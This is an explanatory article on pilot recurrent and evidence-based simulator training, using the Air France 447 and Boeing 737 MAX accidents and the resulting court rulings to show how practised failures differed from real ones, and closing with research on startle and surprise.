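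Part 121 lets airlines use line-oriented simulator training in place of some checks. The Advanced Qualification Program, which the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced in 1990, lets an airline replace much of the standard programme with its own. The airline analyses what each job involves, sets standards of proficiency from that analysis, and evaluates pilots as a crew in a simulated flight. It must also collect data on their performance and send the data to the regulator with names removed. Pilots complete the programme in cycles that initially last up to 24 months, and the regulator can later extend the limit to 36. The programme's method is close to the "systems approach to training" used at nuclear plants, and it depends just as much on the analysts' foresight.

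### Choosing topics from data

Evidence-based training is meant to reduce that dependence on what analysts think of. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, set up the working group that designed it. The group drew on cockpit observations from about 10,000 flights, recorder data from more than 3 million flights, and more than 3,000 accidents and incidents in a US database covering 1962 to 2010. Airlines in the Advanced Qualification Program and a similar scheme also supplied three years of detailed training and flight data.

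Each kind of data misses something. A flight recorder can show that an approach was unstable but not why, and pilots report only what they notice and choose to mention. An observer can see more of the causes, but putting observers on flights takes a lot of staff time.

The group also asked experienced pilots to score possible threats and errors from 1 to 5 on three scales:

- likelihood, meaning how often a pilot would have to intervene;
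- severity, meaning the most likely outcome for a pilot with no training in the event;
- training benefit, meaning how much training would improve that outcome.

The group multiplied each item's three scores and kept every item with a result above the median and a training benefit of at least 3. From the rest, it kept items whose likelihood times severity was above the median for that product. Finally, it kept any remaining items with a training benefit of 4 or 5.

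Suppose an event happens at most once in a career (1), would probably damage the aircraft or injure someone (4), and is unlikely to end safely without training (4). The three scores multiply to 16 out of 125, and likelihood times severity is 4 out of 25. The event would probably fall below both medians, but the last step keeps it. Without that step, the method would tend to discard rare emergencies, which are among the best reasons to have a simulator.

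The scores are still opinions. The severity scale is especially speculative, because airlines don't let untrained pilots fly, so nobody can observe how they would do.

The results differ between generations of aircraft. For the newest jets in the 2013 manual, with two training modules a year, the recommended frequencies include:

| Frequency | Topics |
|---|---|
| Every six months | Engine failure at take-off (as a set manoeuvre), managing automation, manual flying, abandoned landings, monitoring the other pilot |
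| Every year | Malfunctions of aircraft systems, surprise, terrain warnings |
| Every three years | Fire and smoke, an incapacitated pilot, recovery from extreme attitudes or speeds |

Apart from the set manoeuvres, none of the topics that pilots cover every six months is a system failure. In one exercise on managing automation, air traffic control changes the assigned altitude just as the autopilot is levelling off. The autopilot is working as designed, but the crew have to recognise which mode it is in and intervene.

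ICAO replaced the 2013 manual with a new edition in April 2026, but the European and British rules described here were developed from the older one.

### How much simulator time Europe requires

EASA first let airlines use a mixed version that kept the traditional licence and operator checks. In December 2020, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2021/002/R* (2021), the European Union adopted new rules on pilot competence and training that allowed the full programme. One reason for the change was EASA's concern that pilots were relying more and more on automation.

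The programme is optional. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's version of the rule, *ORO.FC.231 Evidence-based training*, lets an airline use it instead of ordinary recurrent training and checking if the regulator approves. The airline must show that it can run the programme with an equivalent level of safety. The programme must have at least six modules over three years, and each pilot must also demonstrate competence on real flights.

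EASA's guidance gives 48 simulator hours every three years as a "notional exemplar" for airlines that choose evidence-based training. An airline can reduce this to as little as 36 hours if it shows equivalent safety. The hours are spread over six modules, so each module takes six to eight hours in a level C or D simulator. Ong and colleagues overstate the requirement when they write that the European Union mandates 48 hours. The British rule itself gives no number and requires enough hours to complete an effective programme.

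### Evaluation first, then training

A module normally starts with the evaluation, a line-oriented flight in which the instructor watches and takes notes. The pilots then practise set manoeuvres, such as an engine failure at take-off, with as much coaching and repetition as they need. The last and longest phase uses more line-oriented scenarios, which the instructor can now interrupt and adapt to weaknesses seen in the evaluation.

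Evaluating the crew first is partly an answer to the objection that checks encourage rehearsal. If a pilot's licence depends on a known list of exercises, both pilot and instructor have good reason to spend their time on that list, and a good result may show mainly that the pilot prepared for the test. ICAO complains that regulation emphasises checking so heavily that airlines often make poor use of very capable simulators. An evaluation at the start lets the instructor see how the crew perform before any practice that day, and leaves the rest of the module for learning.

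Training and checking are only partly separate. A pilot who is still below standard at the end of the module must stop flying passengers until further training fixes the problem. ICAO wants the malfunctions in the evaluation to come from the manufacturer's established list, and wants programme designers, rather than individual instructors, to decide how scenarios vary. This is fairer to the pilots, but if an airline runs the same module for months, the first crews can tell the others what to expect.

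#### The instructor and the debrief

Besides running the simulator, the instructor can sit in one of the pilots' seats and make deliberate mistakes. In this "in-seat instruction", the instructor might select the wrong autopilot mode or enter the wrong altitude, and the other pilot has to notice, speak up and take control if necessary. ICAO wants the errors to be realistic rather than gross. The pilot's response doesn't count towards any grade.

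After a session, the instructor first tells the pilots whether they have passed or need more training, so that they aren't wondering during the discussion. The instructor then asks questions and lets the pilots do most of the talking. ICAO calls this facilitation and considers it more effective than telling pilots what they did wrong, because the pilots work out for themselves what to change. The crew can agree to watch a recording of the session, which the airline should delete afterwards unless the crew wants to keep it.

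Suppose a crew flies through its assigned altitude because the autopilot was in the wrong mode. An instructor who only explains the modes and repeats the exercise may miss the cause. If the instructor asks when each pilot first noticed the problem, the co-pilot may admit to seeing it early and waiting for the captain to speak. This crew needs to practise speaking up, and another lesson on autopilot modes would help little.

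#### Grades, and whether instructors agree

Instructors grade broad competencies, such as communication and manual flying, rather than each failure separately. EASA's *Appendix to Opinion No 08/2019 (A)* (2019) lists nine competencies, the eight in ICAO's manual plus application of knowledge. It recommends grading each from 1 to 5, based on how safe the outcome was and how consistently the pilot showed the right behaviours. A 1 means the situation became unsafe, and the pilot must retrain before returning to unsupervised airline flying. A 2 is good enough to continue, but a pilot who keeps getting 2 in the same competency receives tailored training and, if that doesn't help, extra simulator time within three months.

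Such grades depend heavily on the instructor. EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024) nicknames the strict grader "the butcher" and the lenient one "Santa Claus". It also describes "the lazy", who gives nearly everyone a 3, and "the crazy", who gives too many 1s and 5s. Airlines can have instructors grade the same video and compare the results. They should not show an instructor the same material again within three years.

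Instructors can agree with each other and still all grade too generously. EASA therefore asks airlines to record, once every three years, how pilots perform on traditional exercises, graded by the traditional standards. In one of its hypothetical examples, almost no pilots get a 1, the failing grade, under the new system, but 5% fail the old exercises. Such a gap may mean that the instructors are too lenient or the new scenarios too easy, so the old manoeuvre check is still useful for comparison, despite its faults.

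### Grouping failures by what they demand

No pilot can practise every way an aircraft might fail. ICAO recommends that each pilot practise at least four system malfunctions a year. At four a year, a pilot would need about 55 years to practise the 220 or so malfunctions on the US Army's helicopter simulator.

Evidence-based training deals with this by grouping failures. Under EASA's guidance, people who are or have been qualified on the aircraft type review the manufacturer's malfunctions and keep those that would place a significant demand on a proficient crew. They then decide which of five characteristics each one has:

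- **Immediacy:** the crew must act or decide at once, as when the brakes fail during landing.
- **Complexity:** the crew must follow a complicated procedure, as after several hydraulic failures.
- **Degraded control:** the aircraft is hard to control and handles abnormally, as with jammed flight controls.
- **Lost instruments:** the crew must fly with degraded or alternative displays.
- **Lasting consequences:** the crew must manage the effects long after the failure itself.

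Each year, every pilot should face at least one malfunction with each characteristic. EASA wants the pilot to be at the controls for malfunctions that involve degraded control or lost instruments. Grouped malfunctions that aren't practised in the simulator still need some training, perhaps in a classroom or on a simpler device.

Smoke in the cockpit has two of the characteristics, because the crew must protect themselves immediately and then work through a complicated procedure to find the source and clear the smoke. A fuel leak belongs under lasting consequences. The aircraft may fly well for a while, but the crew must track the remaining fuel, avoid feeding more of it into the leak, and choose somewhere to land. Unreliable airspeed belongs under lost instruments, since the pilot must work out which displays can still be trusted and fly by those.

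An automation failure is harder to classify. In one of ICAO's examples, the automatic flight system fails in poor visibility at the decision altitude, where the crew must either see the runway or climb away. The pilot must immediately abandon the landing and fly the climb by hand. But the people sorting malfunctions are supposed to judge each one apart from its circumstances, and in clear weather at cruising altitude the same failure may require little more than taking hold of the controls. They could therefore drop it from the list as too easy.

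ICAO still includes this exercise in the programme under manual flying, which pilots practise in every module. Silent failures are a bigger gap. If an automatic throttle stops holding the right speed without setting off an alarm, the hardest part may be noticing. ICAO's definition of a malfunction includes failures that the crew cannot readily see, but none of the five characteristics describes how hard a failure is to detect, so an airline could cover all five using only failures that set off an alarm.

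### Does practising one failure prepare a pilot for another?

Under the rule, a pilot who manages one malfunction well counts as proficient in others with the same characteristics, because the crew's work is much the same. Whether a control surface has jammed or the electronic flight controls have partly failed, the pilots need to find out how the aircraft now responds, avoid abrupt manoeuvres and plan a landing the aircraft can still make. The technical details differ, but the crew can look those up in a checklist.

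The data behind evidence-based training, such as accident records and cockpit observations, can show which situations give crews trouble, but they don't directly test whether practising one failure improves performance with another. Researchers could test this by training some crews on jammed controls, giving others the same amount of practice on something unrelated, and then testing both groups on an electronic control failure that neither had practised. ICAO justifies its grouping of failures by the similar demands they place on the crew, which is a plausible argument but much weaker evidence than a result from such an experiment. ICAO also calls the grouping highly desirable rather than essential.

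Airlines could use their own training records to check whether the groups of failures are sound. If they are, a pilot's performance on one failure should predict performance on another from the same group better than on one from a different group. The programme makes this difficult to check because a pilot who has managed one failure in a group doesn't have to face the others, and instructors usually record grades by competency rather than by failure.

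Failures in the same group may also call for different responses. A false airspeed reading and a false attitude display, for example, both count as lost instruments. A pilot with a false airspeed reading can fly by thrust and by attitude, meaning how the aircraft is tilted. But if the attitude display is false, relying on it could be fatal, and airspeed becomes one of the clues to what the aircraft is really doing. Practice with one failure may teach a pilot to compare displays, which should help with the other, but it may also teach the pilot to trust the display that is false in the other.

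The same failure can also make different demands at different points in a flight. A pilot who has practised unreliable airspeed just after take-off has not necessarily learned to handle it at cruising altitude, where the air is thinner and the aircraft responds differently. The crew of Air France 447 met this failure at cruising altitude, at night. ICAO recommends varying when failures occur, but under the grouping rule, success in one of these settings can count for both.

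## Air France 447 and the 737 MAX: when the real failure did not resemble the practised one

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Less than four hours later, the Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. The emergency began with false speed readings, a failure that all three pilots had practised in a simulator. The pilot at the controls had done the exercise four months earlier.

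An aircraft measures its speed through pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked Air France 447's probes temporarily, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority. About a minute after the first sign of trouble, all three speed displays agreed again, but by then the aircraft was entering a stall that lasted until it hit the sea.

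A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and much of the lift disappears. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose and accept losing height.

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

Shortly after 02:00 Universal Time, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in charge. The one flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on that type of aircraft. His colleague had 4,479. They were cruising at 35,000 feet at night, near storm clouds, and had just turned slightly left, probably to avoid weather on the radar.

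At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls switched from "normal law", in which computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. The aircraft began to roll right. The pilot flying took the controls, corrected to the left and pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded briefly, twice.

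Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot correctly said that they had lost the speeds, and then that they were in alternate law. But neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, and the one flying kept making large inputs. Within ten seconds he had raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees in the cruise to 11 degrees.

The other co-pilot read out warning messages in no clear order, noticed that they were climbing, and repeatedly asked the pilot flying to descend, who lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. By 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display was working again and showed 223 knots. At 2:10:49 the nose was about 6 degrees up, the roll was under control, and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees.

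Two seconds later the stall warning came back and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. While it sounded, the pilot flying moved the thrust levers to full power and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

The captain returned at about 2:11:42, and within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the stall had become worse. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and the measured speeds were so low that the computers rejected the readings the warning depended on. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down about half a minute later, the angle of attack decreased, the readings became valid, and the warning started again.

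The right action had brought the alarm back. In an ordinary stall exercise, the alarm stops because the pilot has recovered, so pilots learn to take silence as a good sign. An exercise that ends at the first successful recovery can never show them that silence can also be a bad sign. Nobody can tell from the recordings how much the alarm misled the crew, but its behaviour removed one of the few simple cues they had left.

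The recordings ended at 2:14:28, with the nose still 16 degrees up.

### What the pilots had practised

Air France had added an exercise on unreliable airspeed to its 2008–2009 simulator programme. It differed from the real event in several ways.

| | The exercise | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Climb, shortly after take-off | Cruise, at 35,000 feet |
| Speed information | The same false information from all three sources, according to some pilots | Inconsistent readings, which recovered at different times |
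| Warning messages | None, according to the same pilots | Several, one after another |
| Preparation | A briefing on airspeed failures | No notice |

No messages appeared in the simulator because of how it produced the fault. The aircraft's computers compare three sources of speed data. If all three are wrong by the same amount, the computers detect no disagreement, so the automation stays on and no message appears. The pilot has to notice that the speed doesn't fit the aircraft's attitude and thrust. On Flight 447 the readings disagreed, so the automation disconnected and the messages started. It was easy to notice that something was wrong, but the pilots had to work out which of many signals mattered and what to do first.

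Airbus and Air France had a sensible reason to practise the procedure just after take-off. No airline can rehearse a procedure in every phase of flight, and a false airspeed reading is most dangerous near the ground, while the crew is changing the aircraft's configuration. But the correct response depends on altitude. The memorised settings called for a nose-up attitude of 15 or 10 degrees early in the climb and 5 degrees above 10,000 feet. At 35,000 feet, the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees. He may have been repeating a response meant for low altitude, but this is a guess, because nobody in the cockpit called for the manoeuvre.

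The stall practice resembled the accident even less. Airlines generally taught pilots to recover at the first stall warning, at low altitude, in an exercise where everyone knew the warning was coming. Pilots learned to add full power and lose as little height as possible, which works reasonably well at low altitude, where the engines have power to spare. At high altitude the engines have little spare power, and a pilot who tries to hold height may keep the aircraft in the stall. The co-pilots' recorded stall practice dated from 1998 and 2004, when they qualified on a different aircraft, the Airbus A320. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* also notes that they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

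The captain is a partial exception. His training for the Airbus A300, on which he qualified in 1990, included a stall at 33,000 feet, and a 1997 session combined unreliable airspeed with a study of flight at 35,000 feet. He was away from the controls when that experience would have helped most, and when he returned for the last two and three-quarter minutes, he still didn't recognise the stall. His practice was more than a decade old, and he had missed the start of the emergency.

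The co-pilots were also working without the captain, whom Air France's manual made responsible for calling for emergency manoeuvres and deciding who flew. Airbus instead divided tasks between the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring. The regulations required no special teamwork training for two co-pilots left in charge. At 2:11:37 the co-pilot in the left seat took control and his colleague took it back almost at once, but neither announced it properly.

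A better exercise would also have been limited by the simulator. Manufacturers built its flight models from flight-test data, which covered little of flight beyond the start of a stall. An instructor could have failed the speed readings at 35,000 feet and let a crew practise holding the aircraft steady, but nobody could have guaranteed that the simulator would behave like a real A330 at an angle of attack of 40 degrees.

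### Why the alarms did not lead to the procedure

The BEA distinguishes three ways a pilot can respond to a failure. An automatic response needs a very specific trigger that the pilot has met often. Applying a rule requires the pilot to identify the problem well enough to know which rule fits. If neither is possible, the pilot has to build a new understanding of what is happening, which takes time and attention.

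From this the investigators worked out what has to be true before anyone can count on pilots to deal with a sudden failure:

- the signs are noticeable enough to pull the crew away from what they were doing;
- the signs are credible and relevant;
- the crew can quickly identify which actions or procedure apply;
- the crew has rehearsed the immediate actions until they are automatic;
- nothing else in the cockpit suggests a different action.

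Flight 447 easily met the first condition, since nobody could overlook the autopilot disconnecting, but it failed the third. The A330 shows its warnings on a central screen, which normally helps the crew find the right procedure, but none of the messages indicated that the probes had iced up. The BEA argues that crews need specific training where the displays cannot lead them to the diagnosis. The Air France exercise could hardly have provided that training if no messages appeared in it.

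The crew's response to the long stall warning is harder to explain, because the warning was loud, repeated and correct. The BEA cites research showing that people under a heavy workload can fail to take in an alarm, especially if it is rare or conflicts with what they see. This research makes the crew's behaviour less strange, but it is general evidence and cannot show what these pilots heard or thought.

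The investigators also considered startle a major factor in the loss of control. They criticised recurrent training for relying on repetitive, familiar exercises that did little to develop or test crews' ability to react to the unexpected. Several of the BEA's 41 recommendations concern pilot training, simulators and the exercises flown in them.

### Other crews had the same trouble

The BEA asked whether another crew would have responded in the same way as the crew of Air France 447. It compared reports and statements from crews in 17 other events under similar conditions. Those crews found the situation hard to analyse and rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Some couldn't choose among procedures because there were so many warnings. Others thought the procedure was for when they doubted their speeds, and they were certain the speeds were wrong. The crews noticed the stall warning,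 but many considered it inconsistent with everything else.

The confusion on Flight 447 and the failure to use the procedure were common in similar events, but the crash was not. Some of the other crews controlled attitude and thrust first, which is very close to what the procedure was for. A crew could therefore get through the event without diagnosing it correctly if it kept the aircraft steady until the airspeed readings returned. The sustained nose-up inputs seem to have set Flight 447 apart.

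This evidence is limited because the accounts came from the pilots themselves, and the events may have differed in length, turbulence or the number of blocked probes. Seventeen safe outcomes also don't prove that the danger was small. If each event had independently carried a one-in-ten chance of a crash, all 17 would still have ended safely about one time in six (0.9^17 ≈ 0.17).

The 17 events also expose a weakness in how the industry treated the risk. The BEA points out that a failure may be acceptable only because somebody expects the crew to deal with it. Airbus had published a procedure for false airspeed, and Air France had put it in its manual and its training, which could make replacing the probes look less urgent. But most crews who met the failure didn't use the procedure, so its existence was weak evidence that they were safe.

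Even Air France's written procedure had a gap. The airline had split the Airbus version into an emergency manoeuvre, for when a false speed reading endangered the flight, and a checklist for other cases. A crew that judged the flight safe and went straight to the checklist got no reminder to switch off the automatic systems.

### Pilots, design or training

The BEA, whose mandate excludes assigning blame, summarises the accident as a chain of six events. One is the inconsistent airspeeds and their effect on the automation. The other five are things the pilots did or failed to do, from the first inappropriate inputs to the failure to diagnose the stall. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) describes the report as focused mainly on the pilots, while Flying's *The Final Chapter* describes nearly all the findings as concerning crew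 training and expectations. Both readings are fair, because the list records what went wrong in the cockpit and much of the rest of the report is about why pilots might act that way.

The French courts did have to assign blame, and they have disagreed. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, an appeal chamber sent Airbus and Air France to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both in April 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the trial court accepted that the companies had been imprudent but found no indisputable causal link with the crash.

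Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It rejected the argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the accident. According to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible".

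The court's own summary, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four faults by Airbus:

- it had not added a message explaining the origin of the failure when the first incidents involving three probes occurred;
- it had introduced no stall recovery procedure before the accident;
- it had kept the failure's severity rating at "major" when it should have been "hazardous";
- it had been slow to inform airlines of the danger.

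In the court's view, the rating kept the European regulator from ordering changes to procedures and training, and a higher rating would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded. The court blamed Air France for missing or unsuitable training, and for making too little use of its own crews' reports of iced probes in 2008 and 2009. It found that each of these faults contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty. Its findings on the stall procedure relied partly on experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.

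The French pilots' union SNPL, in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), welcomed the ruling as recognition that the crash was more than an isolated human error. The union was a party to the case and had long opposed blaming the pilots. Airbus, in *AF447 Flight* (2026), announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and pointed out that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Air France also said it would appeal. The court reviews points of law and can order a new trial, so the convictions are not final. No ruling from it had been reported by early December 2026.

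For exercise design, the useful question is broader than the one before a criminal court, which has to decide whether a particular omission certainly contributed to these 228 deaths. An airline has to decide whether its next crew is likely to cope, and the 17 other events gave it good reason for doubt whatever the courts conclude. Those events show that the existing training had not produced the response the procedure depended on, although they don't show that better training would have saved Flight 447.

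### The 737 MAX: one bad sensor, many alarms

Nine years later, a different false reading led to two crashes of a new Boeing aircraft, the 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. If the angle of attack passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor at a time.

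*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened when that sensor was wrong. On Lion Air 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The captain's speed and altitude displays differed from the first officer's. MCAS activated only after the pilots had retracted the flaps, and it then pushed the nose down for ten seconds.

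A pilot could stop MCAS by pressing the trim switches on the control wheel, which move the stabiliser electrically. But if the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot let go. The Lion Air crew went through this cycle more than 20 times in six minutes and did not fully counter the last few inputs.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight, also with a shaking column and disagreeing instruments. After MCAS had activated several times, the captain turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off for good. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and landed safely. The fault was therefore survivable, but even this crew took longer to find the right response than Boeing had assumed,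 since it expected pilots to respond almost at once.

After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to set the cutout switches to off and leave them there. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs, so the switches were probably back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. A written instruction was not enough to make the failure manageable, as had also been true of the A330's speed procedure.

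### What Boeing tested

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and had tested this on pilots in an engineering simulator. It reproduced the hazard by moving the simulated stabiliser at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier forces on the column, and saw the nose drop.

The simulator tests did not include the faulty sensor, so the pilots' control columns did not shake and their speed and altitude displays agreed. The NTSB found that neither the tests nor the safety assessment it reviewed had covered how the additional warnings from a faulty sensor would affect a pilot's choice of procedure.

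Boeing explained that the tests concerned how pilots responded to an unwanted MCAS input, whatever its cause. This is a reasonable first test, because many faults might move the stabiliser, and a test of the movement alone is easy to repeat and to compare between pilots. If pilots could not handle it, there would be no need to test anything harder. But it was a mistake to treat success on this test as evidence that pilots could handle harder cases.

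Boeing assumed in its assessment that pilots would readily recognise the movement, correct it immediately, and treat continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a memorised procedure. On that basis it classified the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing expanded MCAS in March 2016, had pilots evaluate it again in the simulator, and kept the same classification. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses in all three flights with the faulty sensor differed and did not match Boeing's assumptions.

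Koenig and Krisher's *Safety board* reports that Boeing's view after the crashes was that pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. The previous Lion Air crew showed that this was possible. But a safety assessment must estimate how often pilots will manage it, and three crews who all struggled are a poor sign. The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports and left the analysis of the pilots' actions to the countries leading the investigations.

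The NTSB compared the 737 MAX crashes with Air France 447, where messages had also appeared one after another without leading the crew to the right procedure. The BEA had recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning for such cases. By February 2019 the recommendation had been closed, with the response rated "partially adequate". The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that a failure could set off, and to develop standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first.

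### A symptom and its cause

Both cases show that injecting one symptom of a failure tests only how people respond to that symptom. Injecting the cause would produce several symptoms, which appear in a certain order and divide people's attention.

In a 737 MAX simulator, an instructor could inject the cause by making the left angle-of-attack sensor read 20 degrees too high before take-off. With a good enough model, the simulator would then shake the column at lift-off, show disagreeing speeds and altitudes, and activate MCAS once the flaps were up. By the time the stabiliser moved, the crew would already be busy and might have started a checklist for something else. They would have to choose which of three checklists to do first, only one of which is for the stabiliser, whereas a fault with a single checklist requires no such choice.

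To reproduce the cause of the Flight 447 failure, an instructor would block the simulated probes at cruising altitude, so that the readings fail and recover at slightly different times. Giving all three sources the same wrong speed simulates a different fault. That exercise is still useful, because a false speed could occur without any alarm and pilots need to be able to notice it, but it can't replace practice with a fault that sets off a dozen signals at once.

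The stall warning on Flight 447 was true, and the crew needed to act on it, whereas the bad sensor caused a false one on the MAX. A pilot can tell the two apart only by checking the warning against the aircraft's attitude, its thrust and the readings on the other side of the cockpit, so an instructor who injects the warning alone removes the evidence the pilot needs.

Injecting the cause is harder, because any connection missing from the model risks negative training. It is also a poor first lesson, since a pilot who has never used the cutout switches should probably practise using them in isolation before using them with the column shaking.

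### What MAX pilots trained for afterwards

Before the crashes, pilots who already flew the older 737 could qualify on the MAX with a computer-based course and no simulator session. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes that level of training as one of Boeing's design objectives for the aircraft. According to *Flying*, Boeing left out MCAS-specific training because it assumed that pilots would see an MCAS malfunction as runaway trim, a failure they already knew.

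Simulator sessions would have been less useful than they sound, because the simulators had faults. In May 2019 Boeing said it had corrected the MAX simulator software, which had not properly reproduced how hard it could be to turn the manual trim wheel at high speed. Pilots use that wheel to move the stabiliser when the electric trim is switched off, so a crew practising the approved procedure could have found it much easier than the Ethiopian pilots would have.

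In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. When the FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft to fly again that November, it made this training compulsory. Pilots had to practise handling a runaway stabiliser and using the manual trim wheel. The programme also included a false high angle-of-attack reading during take-off, with the accompanying sounds, displays and column shaking. Instructors now simulated the faulty sensor reading as well as the stabiliser's movement.

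The session closely follows the start of the two accident flights, and pilots arrive knowing about both.

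## Whether people can be trained for surprise

Pilots who now rehearse the Lion Air emergency know to expect it, whereas the crew had no warning. A good simulator can reproduce nearly every symptom of a failure, but it can't easily reproduce the surprise.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a brief reflex to a sudden stimulus such as a loud bang. Within about a tenth of a second, the eyes blink, the shoulders rise and the elbows bend. If the threat continues, a longer stress response follows, with a faster heartbeat and quicker breathing. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. A pilot whose main display silently goes blank may be very surprised but hardly startled. A pilot near a thunderstorm may jump at a lightning strike without being very surprised by it.

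Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to measure the two effects separately. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. While flying, they heard a series of numbers and had to click a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. After each scenario, they rated how startled and how surprised they had been.

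Pilots answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on the five-point startle scale, after the researchers adjusted for differences between pilots and between scenarios. Surprise had no significant separate effect. The work of flying mattered more than startle or surprise. With a failed engine, pilots answered about a quarter of a second more slowly than in a normal take-off, and their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower. The delay soon disappeared after a lightning strike, but lasted throughout the measurement when pilots had to struggle with the controls.

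Sorting odd numbers from even ones is a fair test of a pilot's spare attention, but it doesn't test well whether the pilot can correctly explain a strange event, which is where surprise should do the most harm. Chen and colleagues suggest that the events in their study may have been too simple to need much explaining.

### Unexpected times and unexpected kinds

A failure can be unexpected in its timing or in its kind. In a traditional check, the pilot knows that an engine will fail and roughly when. On an ordinary departure, the same failure is familiar but comes without notice. When MCAS pushed the nose down on the Lion Air flight, the pilots faced a system their training had not covered. Air France 447 falls in between, because the crew had practised with false airspeed readings, but in a different form and at a different altitude.

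Both kinds of surprise fade quickly with repetition. An instructor can easily hide the exact moment of a failure, but a pilot who knows that something will break within the hour is already waiting for it. Instructors can counter this by including flights on which nothing goes wrong, but if half the flights are uneventful, half the simulator time goes to work that pilots already do every week. An unexpected kind of failure surprises a crew only once, and may not surprise them at all if an earlier crew has told them about it.

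The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM ran into this problem in a project for the European regulator, EASA, reported in *Startle Effect Management* (2018). Pilots who heard the words "startle" and "simulator" together expected something dreadful. One of the first participants was disappointed when nothing dreadful happened, and was the only one of 44 who felt no better prepared afterwards. The researchers concluded that a simulator can almost never produce the emotions of a real emergency, because everyone inside knows they are safe.

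So an airline can't really get its pilots used to surprise by surprising them repeatedly. It can try to improve what they know about the aircraft when a surprise comes, or what they do in the first few seconds.

### What regulators changed after Air France 447

The BEA addressed eight recommendations on pilot training, instructors and simulators to EASA, numbered FRAN-2012-039 to 046. Three of them have been met, at least on paper. In 042 and 043, the BEA asked for training in working as a crew during unexpected and highly emotional events, and in 046 it asked for surprise in the training scenarios. European rules now require airlines to address startle and surprise in teamwork training, evidence-based training, and training to prevent and recover from upsets, in which an aircraft reaches an extreme attitude or speed. But according to the introduction to the EASA study, knowledge of how to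 do this effectively was limited.

Recommendation 044 was to set criteria for selecting and retraining instructors, so that they would teach to a high and uniform standard. It is partly met where airlines use evidence-based training and compare the grades their instructors give, but evidence-based training is optional.

It is harder to count the other four as met:

- 039 asked for exercises in all the backup modes of the flight controls, so that pilots would recognise which protections they had lost;
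- 040 asked for training that takes account of each aircraft's peculiarities;
- 041 asked for practical exercises to make sure that pilots understand the theory, particularly the mechanics of flight;
- 045 asked for simulators that reproduce abnormal situations more faithfully.

General upset training covers some of this, but it doesn't guarantee that an A330 pilot will ever fly by hand at 35,000 feet without stall protection, which is roughly what recommendations 039 and 041 together would require. Recommendation 045 sets no measurable standard for how faithful a simulator has to be, so nobody could say exactly when a regulator had satisfied it.

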